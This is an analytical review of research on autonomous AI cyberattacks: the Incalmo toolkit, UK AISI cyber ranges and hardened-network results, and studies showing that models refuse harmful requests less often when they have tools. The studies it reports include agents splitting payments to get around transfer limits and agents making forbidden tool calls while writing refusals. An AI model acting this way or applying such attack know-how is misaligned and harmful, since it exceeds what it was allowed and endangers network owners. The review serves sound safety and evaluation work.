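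A language model combined with Incalmo can plan and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human intervention. The trade publication CIO Dive described the study as demonstrating this ability in language models, but what the model contributes to the combination is much less clear. In its own comparison of Claude models, Anthropic reported that the toolkit chose and executed attacks automatically and that the model needed no domain knowledge for that stage.

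The best evidence on this question comes from a related project, *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing decoys, such as fake machines and fake passwords that distract intruders. Its attackers use essentially the same five actions as Incalmo, but a short fixed script, not a language model, selects each action. One script works depth-first. It enters a machine, searches it, copies out any valuable data, and follows the newest lead before returning to older ones. On five undefended networks, including versions of the Equifax, Colonial Pipeline and chain networks, this script achieved all its goals on four and 66% of them on the fifth, averaged over three trials.

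A routine with no understanding of computer security can steal all the data from most of these networks if it is given the five actions. On average it did so on the undefended Equifax network, where several of the language models using Incalmo fell short even in their best runs. The comparison is rough because the two studies' networks are not identical and the Perry scripts can query the same kind of route-finding service. Still, it suggests that planning is the easy part of these attacks once someone has built the actions. The models also often stopped after their first success, which a script never does.

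Code length is another crude indication of how much of the work the framework handles. A script that imitates the Equifax attackers takes 94 lines with Perry's actions and 1,596 without them, so the framework replaces about 94% of the code.

Automation alone isn't enough either. Singer, Lucas and colleagues also tested Caldera, an open-source program that imitates attackers without a language model and comes with more than 1,000 actions. Even its most exhaustive strategy did no better than the shell agents. Incalmo and Perry both extend Caldera, but the Incalmo paper found that none of Caldera's built-in commands could carry out any of the five tasks, so the team had to write the necessary commands. The expert work behind those tasks seems to account for most of the difference on these networks, whether a model or a script does the planning.

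The model can work from a plain description of a goal, so its user does not need to write a script or know what a depth-first search is. It can also read an error message and change its request. These abilities might matter a lot on a network that a script's designers had not foreseen. But the undefended networks in MHBench are a poor test of them, because exhaustive search already works so well there.

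A safeguard that makes the model refuse would not stop the scripted attacker, which has no model. To limit the danger on networks like these, restricting access to the five actions matters more than restricting access to a particular model.

### Known weaknesses and absent defenders

Incalmo can handle layouts it has not encountered before, but it attacks only weaknesses that are already public. It uses a small, hand-compiled library that matches known weaknesses to the code that exploits them. If a network has none of these weaknesses, the task agent could still use stolen passwords but would have no exploit to run. Singer and colleagues reply that real attackers often chain known weaknesses. The Equifax breach supports this, since the attackers entered through a flaw that had been public for two months.

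A bigger concern is that the same team built both the toolkit and the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the team made some of the tools specifically for these scenarios and that an attacker would need to add new ones to threaten real networks. The 37 successes therefore show what happens when a toolkit contains the right expertise for its targets, and can't be used to estimate how likely Incalmo is to get into an arbitrary company.

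The networks also had no active defenders to watch for intruders, change stolen passwords or disconnect captured machines, so an agent could make easily detected mistakes for its full 75 minutes without being stopped. Singer was uncertain whether modern defences would stop such attacks, according to SC Media's *Automated cyberattacks possible with LLMs, study finds*.

In *Perry*, Singer and colleagues measured how much defences can change the result. They ran the depth-first script against networks with decoys, and then against networks that also had detailed monitoring to detect anyone who touched one. The table gives the average share of its goals the script achieved.

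| Network | No defence | Decoys | Decoys and detailed monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Colonial Pipeline | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Enterprise | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Star | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Chain | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Decoys alone barely affected the script, because it had time to try every route, including the false ones. Monitoring stopped the script almost completely on four networks, but on the Colonial Pipeline network the script still captured more than half the devices.

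Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model given a shell, reacted differently. It stole data in 2 of 10 attempts without decoys and in none of 30 attempts across three kinds of decoy defence. Two successes are too few to draw much of a conclusion about how the decoys changed its success rate. Stronger evidence of their effect is that the model directed about 90% of its commands at them.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) added AI defenders to MHBench. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary security tools instead of Incalmo, and each session lasted 60 minutes. With no defender, the attacker took all 6 flags on a small version of the Equifax network and 20 of 30 on a larger company network. A defender on one machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still took 18 to 21 flags, because other machines had the same weakness. When a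 single defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker took no flags on either network, and the defender cost less than $3 in model fees.

The defending agents got this result on the larger network by blocking incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A company that did this to its own web servers would also shut out its customers. The experiment shows that MHBench scores depend heavily on the lack of opposition, but it leaves open how well a defender would do while keeping the business running.

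These limits make some of the publicity around Incalmo look overstated. A press release on Business Wire described the test networks as "enterprise-grade", but *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, lists them among benchmarks that are still too small, simple and static to support conclusions about large real companies.

The known weaknesses and the absence of defenders weaken the comparison between interfaces much less, because the shell agents faced the same conditions and still failed on 37 networks. Adding defences might narrow or widen the gap between the shell agents and the task agents. An agent that issues hundreds of mistaken commands should be easier to detect than one that makes a few correct requests, but the task agents may also run noisy scans, since nobody designed these agents to avoid detection.

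### Publishing the toolkit

Singer, Lucas and colleagues released Incalmo, MHBench and the rest of their code publicly, while acknowledging that attackers could use it. They argue that security tools useful to both attackers and defenders, such as programs that find bugs or generate attack code, have a long history, and they believe these tools have helped defenders more. They expect the same of automated red teams. Many organisations can't test their networks often because human red teams are expensive, and a test that costs $15 would change that. They add that real attackers already use language models, and they want defenders to benefit from the models too.

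As a precaution, the researchers told leading AI companies about their results so that the companies could monitor for this kind of use and build safeguards if they wished. One such safeguard had already kept several OpenAI models out of the study. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reported before the release that the researchers would restrict the built-in attack library to known and safe vulnerabilities.

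Incalmo may also lower the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic, one of whose researchers helped build it, warned that malicious actors may find multistage attacks easier as models improve and become cheaper. The ablations strengthen this concern somewhat, because they show that most of the expertise is in the toolkit, which small models can operate. If most of it were in the model, publishing the toolkit would give away little, and AI companies could control access to the rest. A company that monitors its own models will not see an attacker who runs Incalmo with someone else's model or replaces the model with a script.

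The restricted library is a better precaution, at least at first. It holds attacks on weaknesses that defenders can already fix, and ordinary attack tools have offered code for known weaknesses for many years. Incalmo mainly adds the ability to link the steps together without an expert.

However, the restriction applies only to what the library contained on release. Incalmo was designed to be easy to extend, and the Incalmo paper mentions attacks on previously unknown weaknesses as one possible addition. Most people who download the toolkit lack the skill to write such an attack, but once one person has written it, everyone else can request it through the same five tasks.

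## What newer models do with an ordinary shell

Incalmo helped models that could not attack a network by themselves, but some newer models can. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (January 2026) described new tests on the Incalmo networks without the toolkit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a shell on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard security-testing programs. It stole all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network in two of five trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a little over a year earlier, had failed all five.

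These counts are weak evidence by themselves. If the two models were equally good and two of the ten trials succeeded, both successes would fall to Sonnet 4.5 about 22% of the time. How it succeeded is more informative. According to Anthropic, the model immediately recognised a publicly documented flaw and wrote working code to exploit it, without looking the flaw up or correcting a first draft. In Incalmo, a task agent does that work using an expert's library, whereas Sonnet 4.5 could supply this part of the expertise itself.

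Equifax is probably an easy case, since the breach is famous and people have written about the flaw for years. Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in the comparison. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did better with ordinary security tools on the undefended networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used.

### More steps for the same budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the same change across more models. It built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to The Decoder. The agent can connect to the network but has no passwords, and must take data from a protected internal database. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical equipment.

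AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Progress was much slower on the industrial range, where the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps.

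A larger budget also helped. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the top. AISI describes the relationship as log-linear, which means that each multiplication of the budget adds about the same number of steps:

steps ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

For Opus 4.6, *a* is 9.8. Its average at 100 million tokens was 16, so *b* is about 6. If the line continued to a billion tokens, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. By this rough estimate, switching to the newer model added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in token budget would have. The line can't continue forever, because the attack has only 32 steps.

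The effect of the budget matters for any attempt to limit danger by withholding special tools, because building Incalmo took expert knowledge, while anyone with money can let an agent run for longer.

AISI's agents had more than a bare shell. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the data, describes agents that reason and act in a simple loop, with Kali's programs and some additional security tools. The results therefore show how models compare with fairly ordinary tools, and probably overstate what the same models would do with a shell alone.

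### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later counted 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

That later count comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally good versions with nine successes in twenty attempts would split them at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower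 is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The institute has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a person. The paper gives 14 hours for a human expert, and the post on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours. Because the estimates differ this much for the same attack, the step counts are a safer basis for comparing models.

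The step counts also have a weakness, because the steps differ a lot in length. In the paper, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but AISI judged this to be worth only about 6 of the expert's 14 hours of work (43%). The later steps must take longer on average.

Neither range had active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

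### AgentCyberRange and the problem of paired tools

In June 2026 a group at Fudan University released a larger public test with two parts (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*). The web part has 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications. Eighteen of these weaknesses were not publicly known, and the researchers planted another 36 behind realistic pages. The network part has eight cyber ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys that lead nowhere. Some ranges run anti-virus software, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins.

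Each task comes with three levels of hints. At the lowest level, the agent receives only an address. At the middle level, it also learns which web pages have weaknesses or, for network tasks, receives a map of the internal network. The highest level adds the type of each web weakness or, for network tasks, specific known flaws and details such as where passwords have leaked.

GPT-5.5 did best. With no hints beyond the address, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts. More concrete hints about where to look raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%, so finding the weak points was a large part of the difficulty. Even with these hints, it failed more than half of the tasks.

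Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, much as the older shell agents had in the Incalmo study. In one failed task, the agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next machine.

GPT-5.5 did better without a ready-made tool in one pair of attempts against the same vulnerable service. In one attempt, it used a standard attack framework and failed. In the other, it still had the framework available but wrote its own code and got in. This is a single case, and GPT-5.5's results varied a lot between attempts, but succeeding this way would have been surprising from the models in the first Incalmo study.

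The table gives the results from runs without extra hints. The scores are harder to interpret than they look because the researchers ran most models in the harness that each model's developer makes or recommends.

| Harness | Model | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
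| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| Kimi Code | Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Every agent had the same attacking machine, security programs and instructions for using them. The harnesses differed, however, and no model ran in more than one. GPT-5.5 solved about twice as many network tasks as Opus 4.7, but the table cannot show how much of that lead is due to the model and how much to its harness, Codex.

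The three models that share Claude Code allow a slightly better comparison, because their differences cannot come from the harness alone. But Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Opus 4.7, so Opus may have been trained more with that harness than the other two. The reported rates for Opus also exclude 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue.

Pairing each model with its usual harness is a reasonable way to find out what a customer of each company could do today, but a poor way to find out what the interface contributes. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system from August that builds cyber ranges automatically, ran four models with the same prompt, attack tools and limits. That makes the models easier to compare, but it cannot measure the value of the tools, since every model had the same ones. To separate the effects of the model and the interface, an evaluator has to run the same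 models in several harnesses, as Singer and colleagues did with Incalmo and the shell.

### A hardened network in December 2026

By autumn, some of these tests had become too easy for the strongest models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported success rates on its network attack exercises of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models performed almost the same on its exercises in avoiding detection, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Irregular had not seen Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

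On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

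Sol's failure shows that an easy test can hide a large difference between models. Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 6 percentage points apart on Irregular's network exercises, but on Zero Energy, Sol always failed while GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

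Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents started on a Kali machine with access to the network but no passwords for it, and were given only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, far longer than the five hours in the headlines, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. AgentCyberRange limits each task to two hours, so a model might run out of time there and still be able to finish the job for an attacker willing to wait until the next day.

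The result has serious limits as a prediction about real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and AISI had to disable one important Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. The comparison between models still holds, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and never got through.

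### Two ways to read the trend

One plausible account is that special tools show early what models will soon do without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could steal data from the Equifax network with Incalmo, and about a year later Sonnet 4.5 could do it with a shell. Another plausible account is that good tools help at every level of ability, so once a model can handle the old networks by itself, the same tools, or better ones, let it handle harder networks it could not manage alone.

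A toolkit's advantage is a model's success rate with the toolkit minus its success rate with a shell. Withholding the toolkit but leaving the shell in place can reduce the model's success rate by at most this difference. Because success rates can't exceed 100%, the advantage on a fixed network must shrink once the model's success rate with a shell becomes high. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with a shell, even a perfect toolkit can add only 10 percentage points.

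This is why the Equifax result fits both accounts. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to run the same strong model with and without an expert toolkit, on a network hard enough that the model often fails with only a shell.

Anthropic's January test came close to this. Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on five of nine networks without the toolkit, so although it had partly caught up on one network, it still depended on special tools elsewhere. That supports the second account, but only for a model that several others have since overtaken.

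A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen appears to support the second account more strongly. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranked 18 American and Chinese models on finding weaknesses in software and breaking into a company network. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), each model issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos could take over the network without first being given a stolen password. When Booz Allen then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, that model matched Mythos.

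So in September 2026, extra software could still make a weak model perform as well as the best model without it. But both accounts predict this. If tools give an early view of what later models can do, a weak model with good tools should resemble a stronger model without them. The result would favour the second account only if Mythos also improved a lot with the same harness. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the United States should invest faster in AI for attack and defence. It has since tested newer models and revised the ranking.

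Zorz notes that AISI expects a better harness could improve its Zero Energy results too. That expectation is reasonable, but AISI did not measure the difference, and two models already succeed every time, so they could improve only in speed and cost.

The first account is better supported where the toolkit mainly contains information about known attacks. Sonnet 4.5 could write the Equifax attack from memory, and GPT-5.5 wrote its own code after a standard framework failed. AISI had planted no route in Zero Energy that a toolkit's designer could have anticipated, and the agents made the tools they needed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* makes a similar observation about more ordinary work, noting that a general coding agent can now write and run scripts on demand.

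This last ability means that withholding a toolkit may not keep an agent from having one. A shell lets an agent write a program, save it and run it again, so a sufficiently skilled model can raise the abstraction level of its own interface by turning a long series of commands into one, which it can use for the rest of the attack. Tools may still help models at every level of ability, as the second account predicts, but the person who chose the original tools loses control over which ones the agent has.

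The evidence suggests that a harness's ready-made knowledge of publicly known vulnerabilities loses its value fairly quickly. Other parts of a harness, such as a good memory for what the agent has already tried, may remain useful for longer, but studies have not yet established how much they help the strongest models.

### How long a limit on tools lasts

Withholding the toolkit led to a delay of roughly a year on the Equifax network, counting from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to that of Sonnet 4.5. The delay was longer on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 made no progress with a shell.

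AISI's measurements suggest that such delays are getting shorter. AISI estimates how long a security task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. These are separate, shorter exercises, and the estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six of them, so the exact rate is uncertain.

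Suppose a toolkit lets a model complete tasks *k* times as long as it could with a shell. If the manageable length doubles every *d* months, plain models catch up after

delay = *d* · log₂ *k*

If a toolkit lets a model manage tasks four times as long, the delay is 16 months at the older rate and a little over 9 months at the newer one. The factor of four is only an illustration, and a toolkit's value may not reduce to a single factor. But under the formula, even a much better toolkit adds only a little to the delay, because doubling *k* adds one doubling period, which is less than five months at the newer rate.

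The delay also varies by user. An attacker with one of the best models may gain little from Incalmo, while one with the 15th-ranked model could gain a lot. Withholding a toolkit can therefore still be useful after the leading models no longer need it.

A limit on what an agent can reach weakens like this only if the barrier is flawed, and Zero Energy accidentally included such a flaw. AISI intended the agents to break into the outer machines before they could contact the protected services inside. A router misconfiguration let the agents disguise outside connections as internal ones and skip the first stage of the attack.

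## How access to tools changes what a model refuses

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so that test measured what the models can do. A model with its safeguards on may refuse, which makes the chance of a harmful outcome a product of two factors:

P(agent completes the harmful task) = P(it attempts the task) × P(it succeeds, given an attempt)

The second factor is ability, and the first is willingness. An interface can change a model's willingness even when its ability stays the same.

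Giving a model harmless versions of harmful tasks can separate its willingness to do them from its ability. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. The model completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall for an intruder, and 82.7% of harmless tasks with the same structure and difficulty. It refused none of the harmless tasks. If the tasks it refused were no harder than the rest, it was willing to attempt about 72% of the harmful tasks (59.6/82.7).

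### Attempted and completed violations

An agent attempts a violation when it requests a forbidden action, and completes the violation only if the action takes effect. A permission that blocks the call stops the agent from completing the violation, but not necessarily from attempting it.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank to study how access to tools affects safety alignment. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same requests in three settings: text only, tools with violations allowed, and tools with violations blocked. The requests resembled ordinary bank business, but some had unclear wording, required arithmetic, or appealed to authority or an emergency.

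In text, Llama never recommended breaking the rules. With tools, it attempted or completed a violation on 63% of the plain requests and 85% of the unclear ones. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model refused in text to transfer $2,000, but with tools it split the payment into two $1,000 transfers.

On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers that stopped the agent, but it may simply reflect their decision to block violations in one of the two tool settings. They report 100 runs for this comparison, which matches 50 in each setting. If Llama attempted 41 violations in each, it attempted 82 in total and completed only the 41 that the researchers allowed. Counting attempts separately is still useful, because a record of completed transfers would have missed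 half of them.

The large numbers make the comparison between text and tools look stronger than it is. Models could not make transfers in the text setting, so it tested only what they said. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text, but Mistral gave advice that broke the rules on 18% of two types of request. The study also covers only one task and two older open-weight models.

### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

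Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether a model's words reliably indicate its actions. They gave simulated tools to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. The tasks came from six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and most asked for data the model should not access. The study's main measure, GAP, counts runs in which the model requests a forbidden tool call but its final message refuses and reveals no personal data.

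The full study has 17,420 runs, including legitimate requests as controls. Some runs included instructions to check that each action was authorised and to protect personal data. These instructions helped every model. For example, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of harmful runs with them and 31% with neutral instructions. But 219 GAP cases remained, about 5% of the harmful runs with safety-focused instructions.

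Cartagena and Teixeira did not run a separate condition without tools, so their results cannot show that tools made the models less likely to refuse. The final message also comes after all the tool calls, so a model might look up a record and then decline to share it because it is confidential. On a real system, the model would already have accessed the record.

Blocking forbidden calls probably inflates the measure too. The researchers blocked them in a third of the runs, and those runs produced about half of the GAP cases. The published rates imply about 1,000 cases across all instructions, of which only 511 came from runs without blocking. A response that a record cannot be opened may result from the block, but the automatic scoring could count it as a refusal. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the study could have missed a change smaller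 than about 10 percentage points.

Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of harmful runs under neutral instructions, which made it look much safer than the other models. But in 74% of those runs, it made no calls at all. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation in its written reasoning but still tried to read several passwords and keys, expecting the tools' own access controls to stop anything improper. The harness blocked those calls, but a system without such controls would have let them through.

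Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similar mismatch in seven small open-weight models. When the models called a tool to retrieve a web page related to a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn in 33.6% of calls. That timing makes it less likely that they were refusing because of what they had just read.

Conversely, a model that doesn't use its tools hasn't necessarily refused the request. Mistral 7B retrieved the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but for another 60% it gave a harmful answer from memory.

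### The same request with and without tools

To find out whether tools reduce refusals, researchers need to present the same request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,304 prompts in groups of three. Each group contains a chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. The table shows how often five open-weight models refused harmful requests in chat and how often those refused requests led to unsafe calls when tools were available.

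| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, ordinary wording | Unsafe call, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Command R's rates are low partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

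The prompts for the tool conditions also name particular tools, so the wording changes along with the tools. The measure counts changes in only one direction, from a refusal to an unsafe call. Rewording a borderline request could produce some of these changes even without tools.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these influences better by keeping each harmful request the same and changing the surrounding instructions and tools step by step. Refusal rates fell in all eight open-weight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table gives the rates for four of them.

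| Model | Chat | Instructions for an agent, but no tools | Tools listed, but told to answer in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Telling a model to behave like an agent made little difference. Listing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, depending on the model, even though the request ended with an instruction to answer in prose. The general instructions in that condition still told the model to call tools, which could have confused it. When the researchers removed this conflict, listing the tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

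Chat tests would have missed some large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused 94% of the requests in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused only 10% and Gemma 78%.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Rodríguez and colleagues used another model to judge the chat answers but searched for specific calls in the tool conditions. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before acting.

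### Results on stronger models

Stronger models also refuse less when they have tools, but the effect was much smaller in the best available comparison. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Each harmful request paired a picture with text, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The tools could zoom in on the image, read text in it, label objects or run code on it.

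All 11 models refused harmful requests less often with the tools. The share they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 27.1% to 31.4%. The increase was larger in a separate test of Google's own image-examining agent, which failed to refuse 48.2% of harmful requests, compared with 33.1% for the underlying model alone.

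These tools only help a model examine a picture, not pick a pocket, so refusals can drop even when the tools add nothing to the agent's ability to do the harm. For the same reason, the smaller effect does not show that stronger models are safer with tools that can act. None of these comparisons with and without tools includes the GPT-6 models that completed Zero Energy.

### Whether abstraction level affects refusals

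The closest evidence on abstraction level comes from Tian and colleagues, who gave models the same harmful tasks through a terminal and through a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. A terminal command usually does more than a click. Overall, the models refused less and completed more of the tasks with the terminal. GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks with the terminal and 21% with the graphical interface, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 65% and 17%.

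Much of the difference in completed tasks comes from ability. Agents with the graphical interface often opened the wrong application and got stuck there. The interfaces also return different observations, text in one and screenshots in the other, which could affect refusals. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that larger actions make a model less likely to refuse.

A cleaner test would keep the goal and the agent's reach the same and vary only how much each call does, as Xu and colleagues did for software repair. None of these refusal studies did this, so it is unclear whether a model would be more likely to refuse Incalmo's "move onto another machine" task or the individual commands that carry it out. The high-level call makes the purpose clearer but hides the details of the attack.

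Renaming a tool can change how often a model refuses to use it, even if the tool does the same thing. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether models choose harmful tools, found that changes in tool names could raise harmful choices up to fourfold. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. An evaluator who gives a dangerous tool a vague name may therefore measure a different refusal rate from one who names it plainly. Plain names may also be an easy way to get more refusals, but they don't protect against someone who can edit the tool list.

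### Refusal training done mostly on text

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that training causes the mismatch between words and actions. Developers have mainly taught models to refuse by rewarding safe text. If a model chooses its tool calls through a partly separate process, that training may not fully carry over to those calls.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its tool calls for such requests. They trained seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, the rate of tool calls for harmful requests then fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the rate for harmless requests stayed at about 95% or higher. The other four runs were inconclusive because training also disrupted ordinary tool use.

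This result is evidence that the models don't use completely separate processes for words and actions, although it comes from only one training run per model. It does not show that a lack of training on tool calls caused the original gap. A better test would be to train copies of the same model on text refusals, refused tool calls, or both, and compare the results.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that a model's internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests when the model had tools. However, a request had to register as more harmful than it did without tools before the model would refuse. They could not determine which stage of training produced this higher threshold.

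Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In four of their five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level during harmful requests reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma. The weakened signal therefore explains part of the problem. In most of the reversed cases, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

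### Diluted context

Takehi and colleagues propose two causes for their results. One is context dilution, in which tool results fill the model's context and make the original request less prominent. The other is "safety focus displacement", in which the model concentrates on describing what its tools found and pays less attention to safety.

In a test of dilution, repeating the request and image just before the final answer lowered the rate of failed refusals by 7.6% on average. This supports dilution as the cause, but a reminder might increase refusals whatever the cause. Models that made more tool calls also had higher rates of failed refusals. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is already going to answer has more use for calls that examine the image.

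The evidence for safety focus displacement is indirect. Even when models refused successfully, 52% of their answers began by describing the image if they had tools, compared with about 19% if they did not. This shows that the models answered differently, but not that the difference causes failed refusals. Another test counts somewhat against this explanation, because a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% compared with 34.0%). Detailed new observations therefore do not seem necessary for refusals to fail.

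A longer context can also make models safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tool tasks before receiving a harmful request. Safe behaviour increased in every model, by 9 to 52 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 6% with no earlier tasks to 58% after 20.

The two findings are compatible if the position of the added text matters. Sun and colleagues added ordinary tasks before the harmful request, so the request was still recent when the model had to decide whether to refuse. In the image tests, tool results came between the request and the final answer. Neither study varied the distance between the request and the model's response while keeping the total length the same.

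### A harmful goal hidden by small steps

An agent that considers only one step at a time may miss the purpose of a task. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, an early test, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared agents that planned all their actions at once with agents that chose them one by one. They identified working step by step as one of three features that made web agents more likely to follow harmful instructions.

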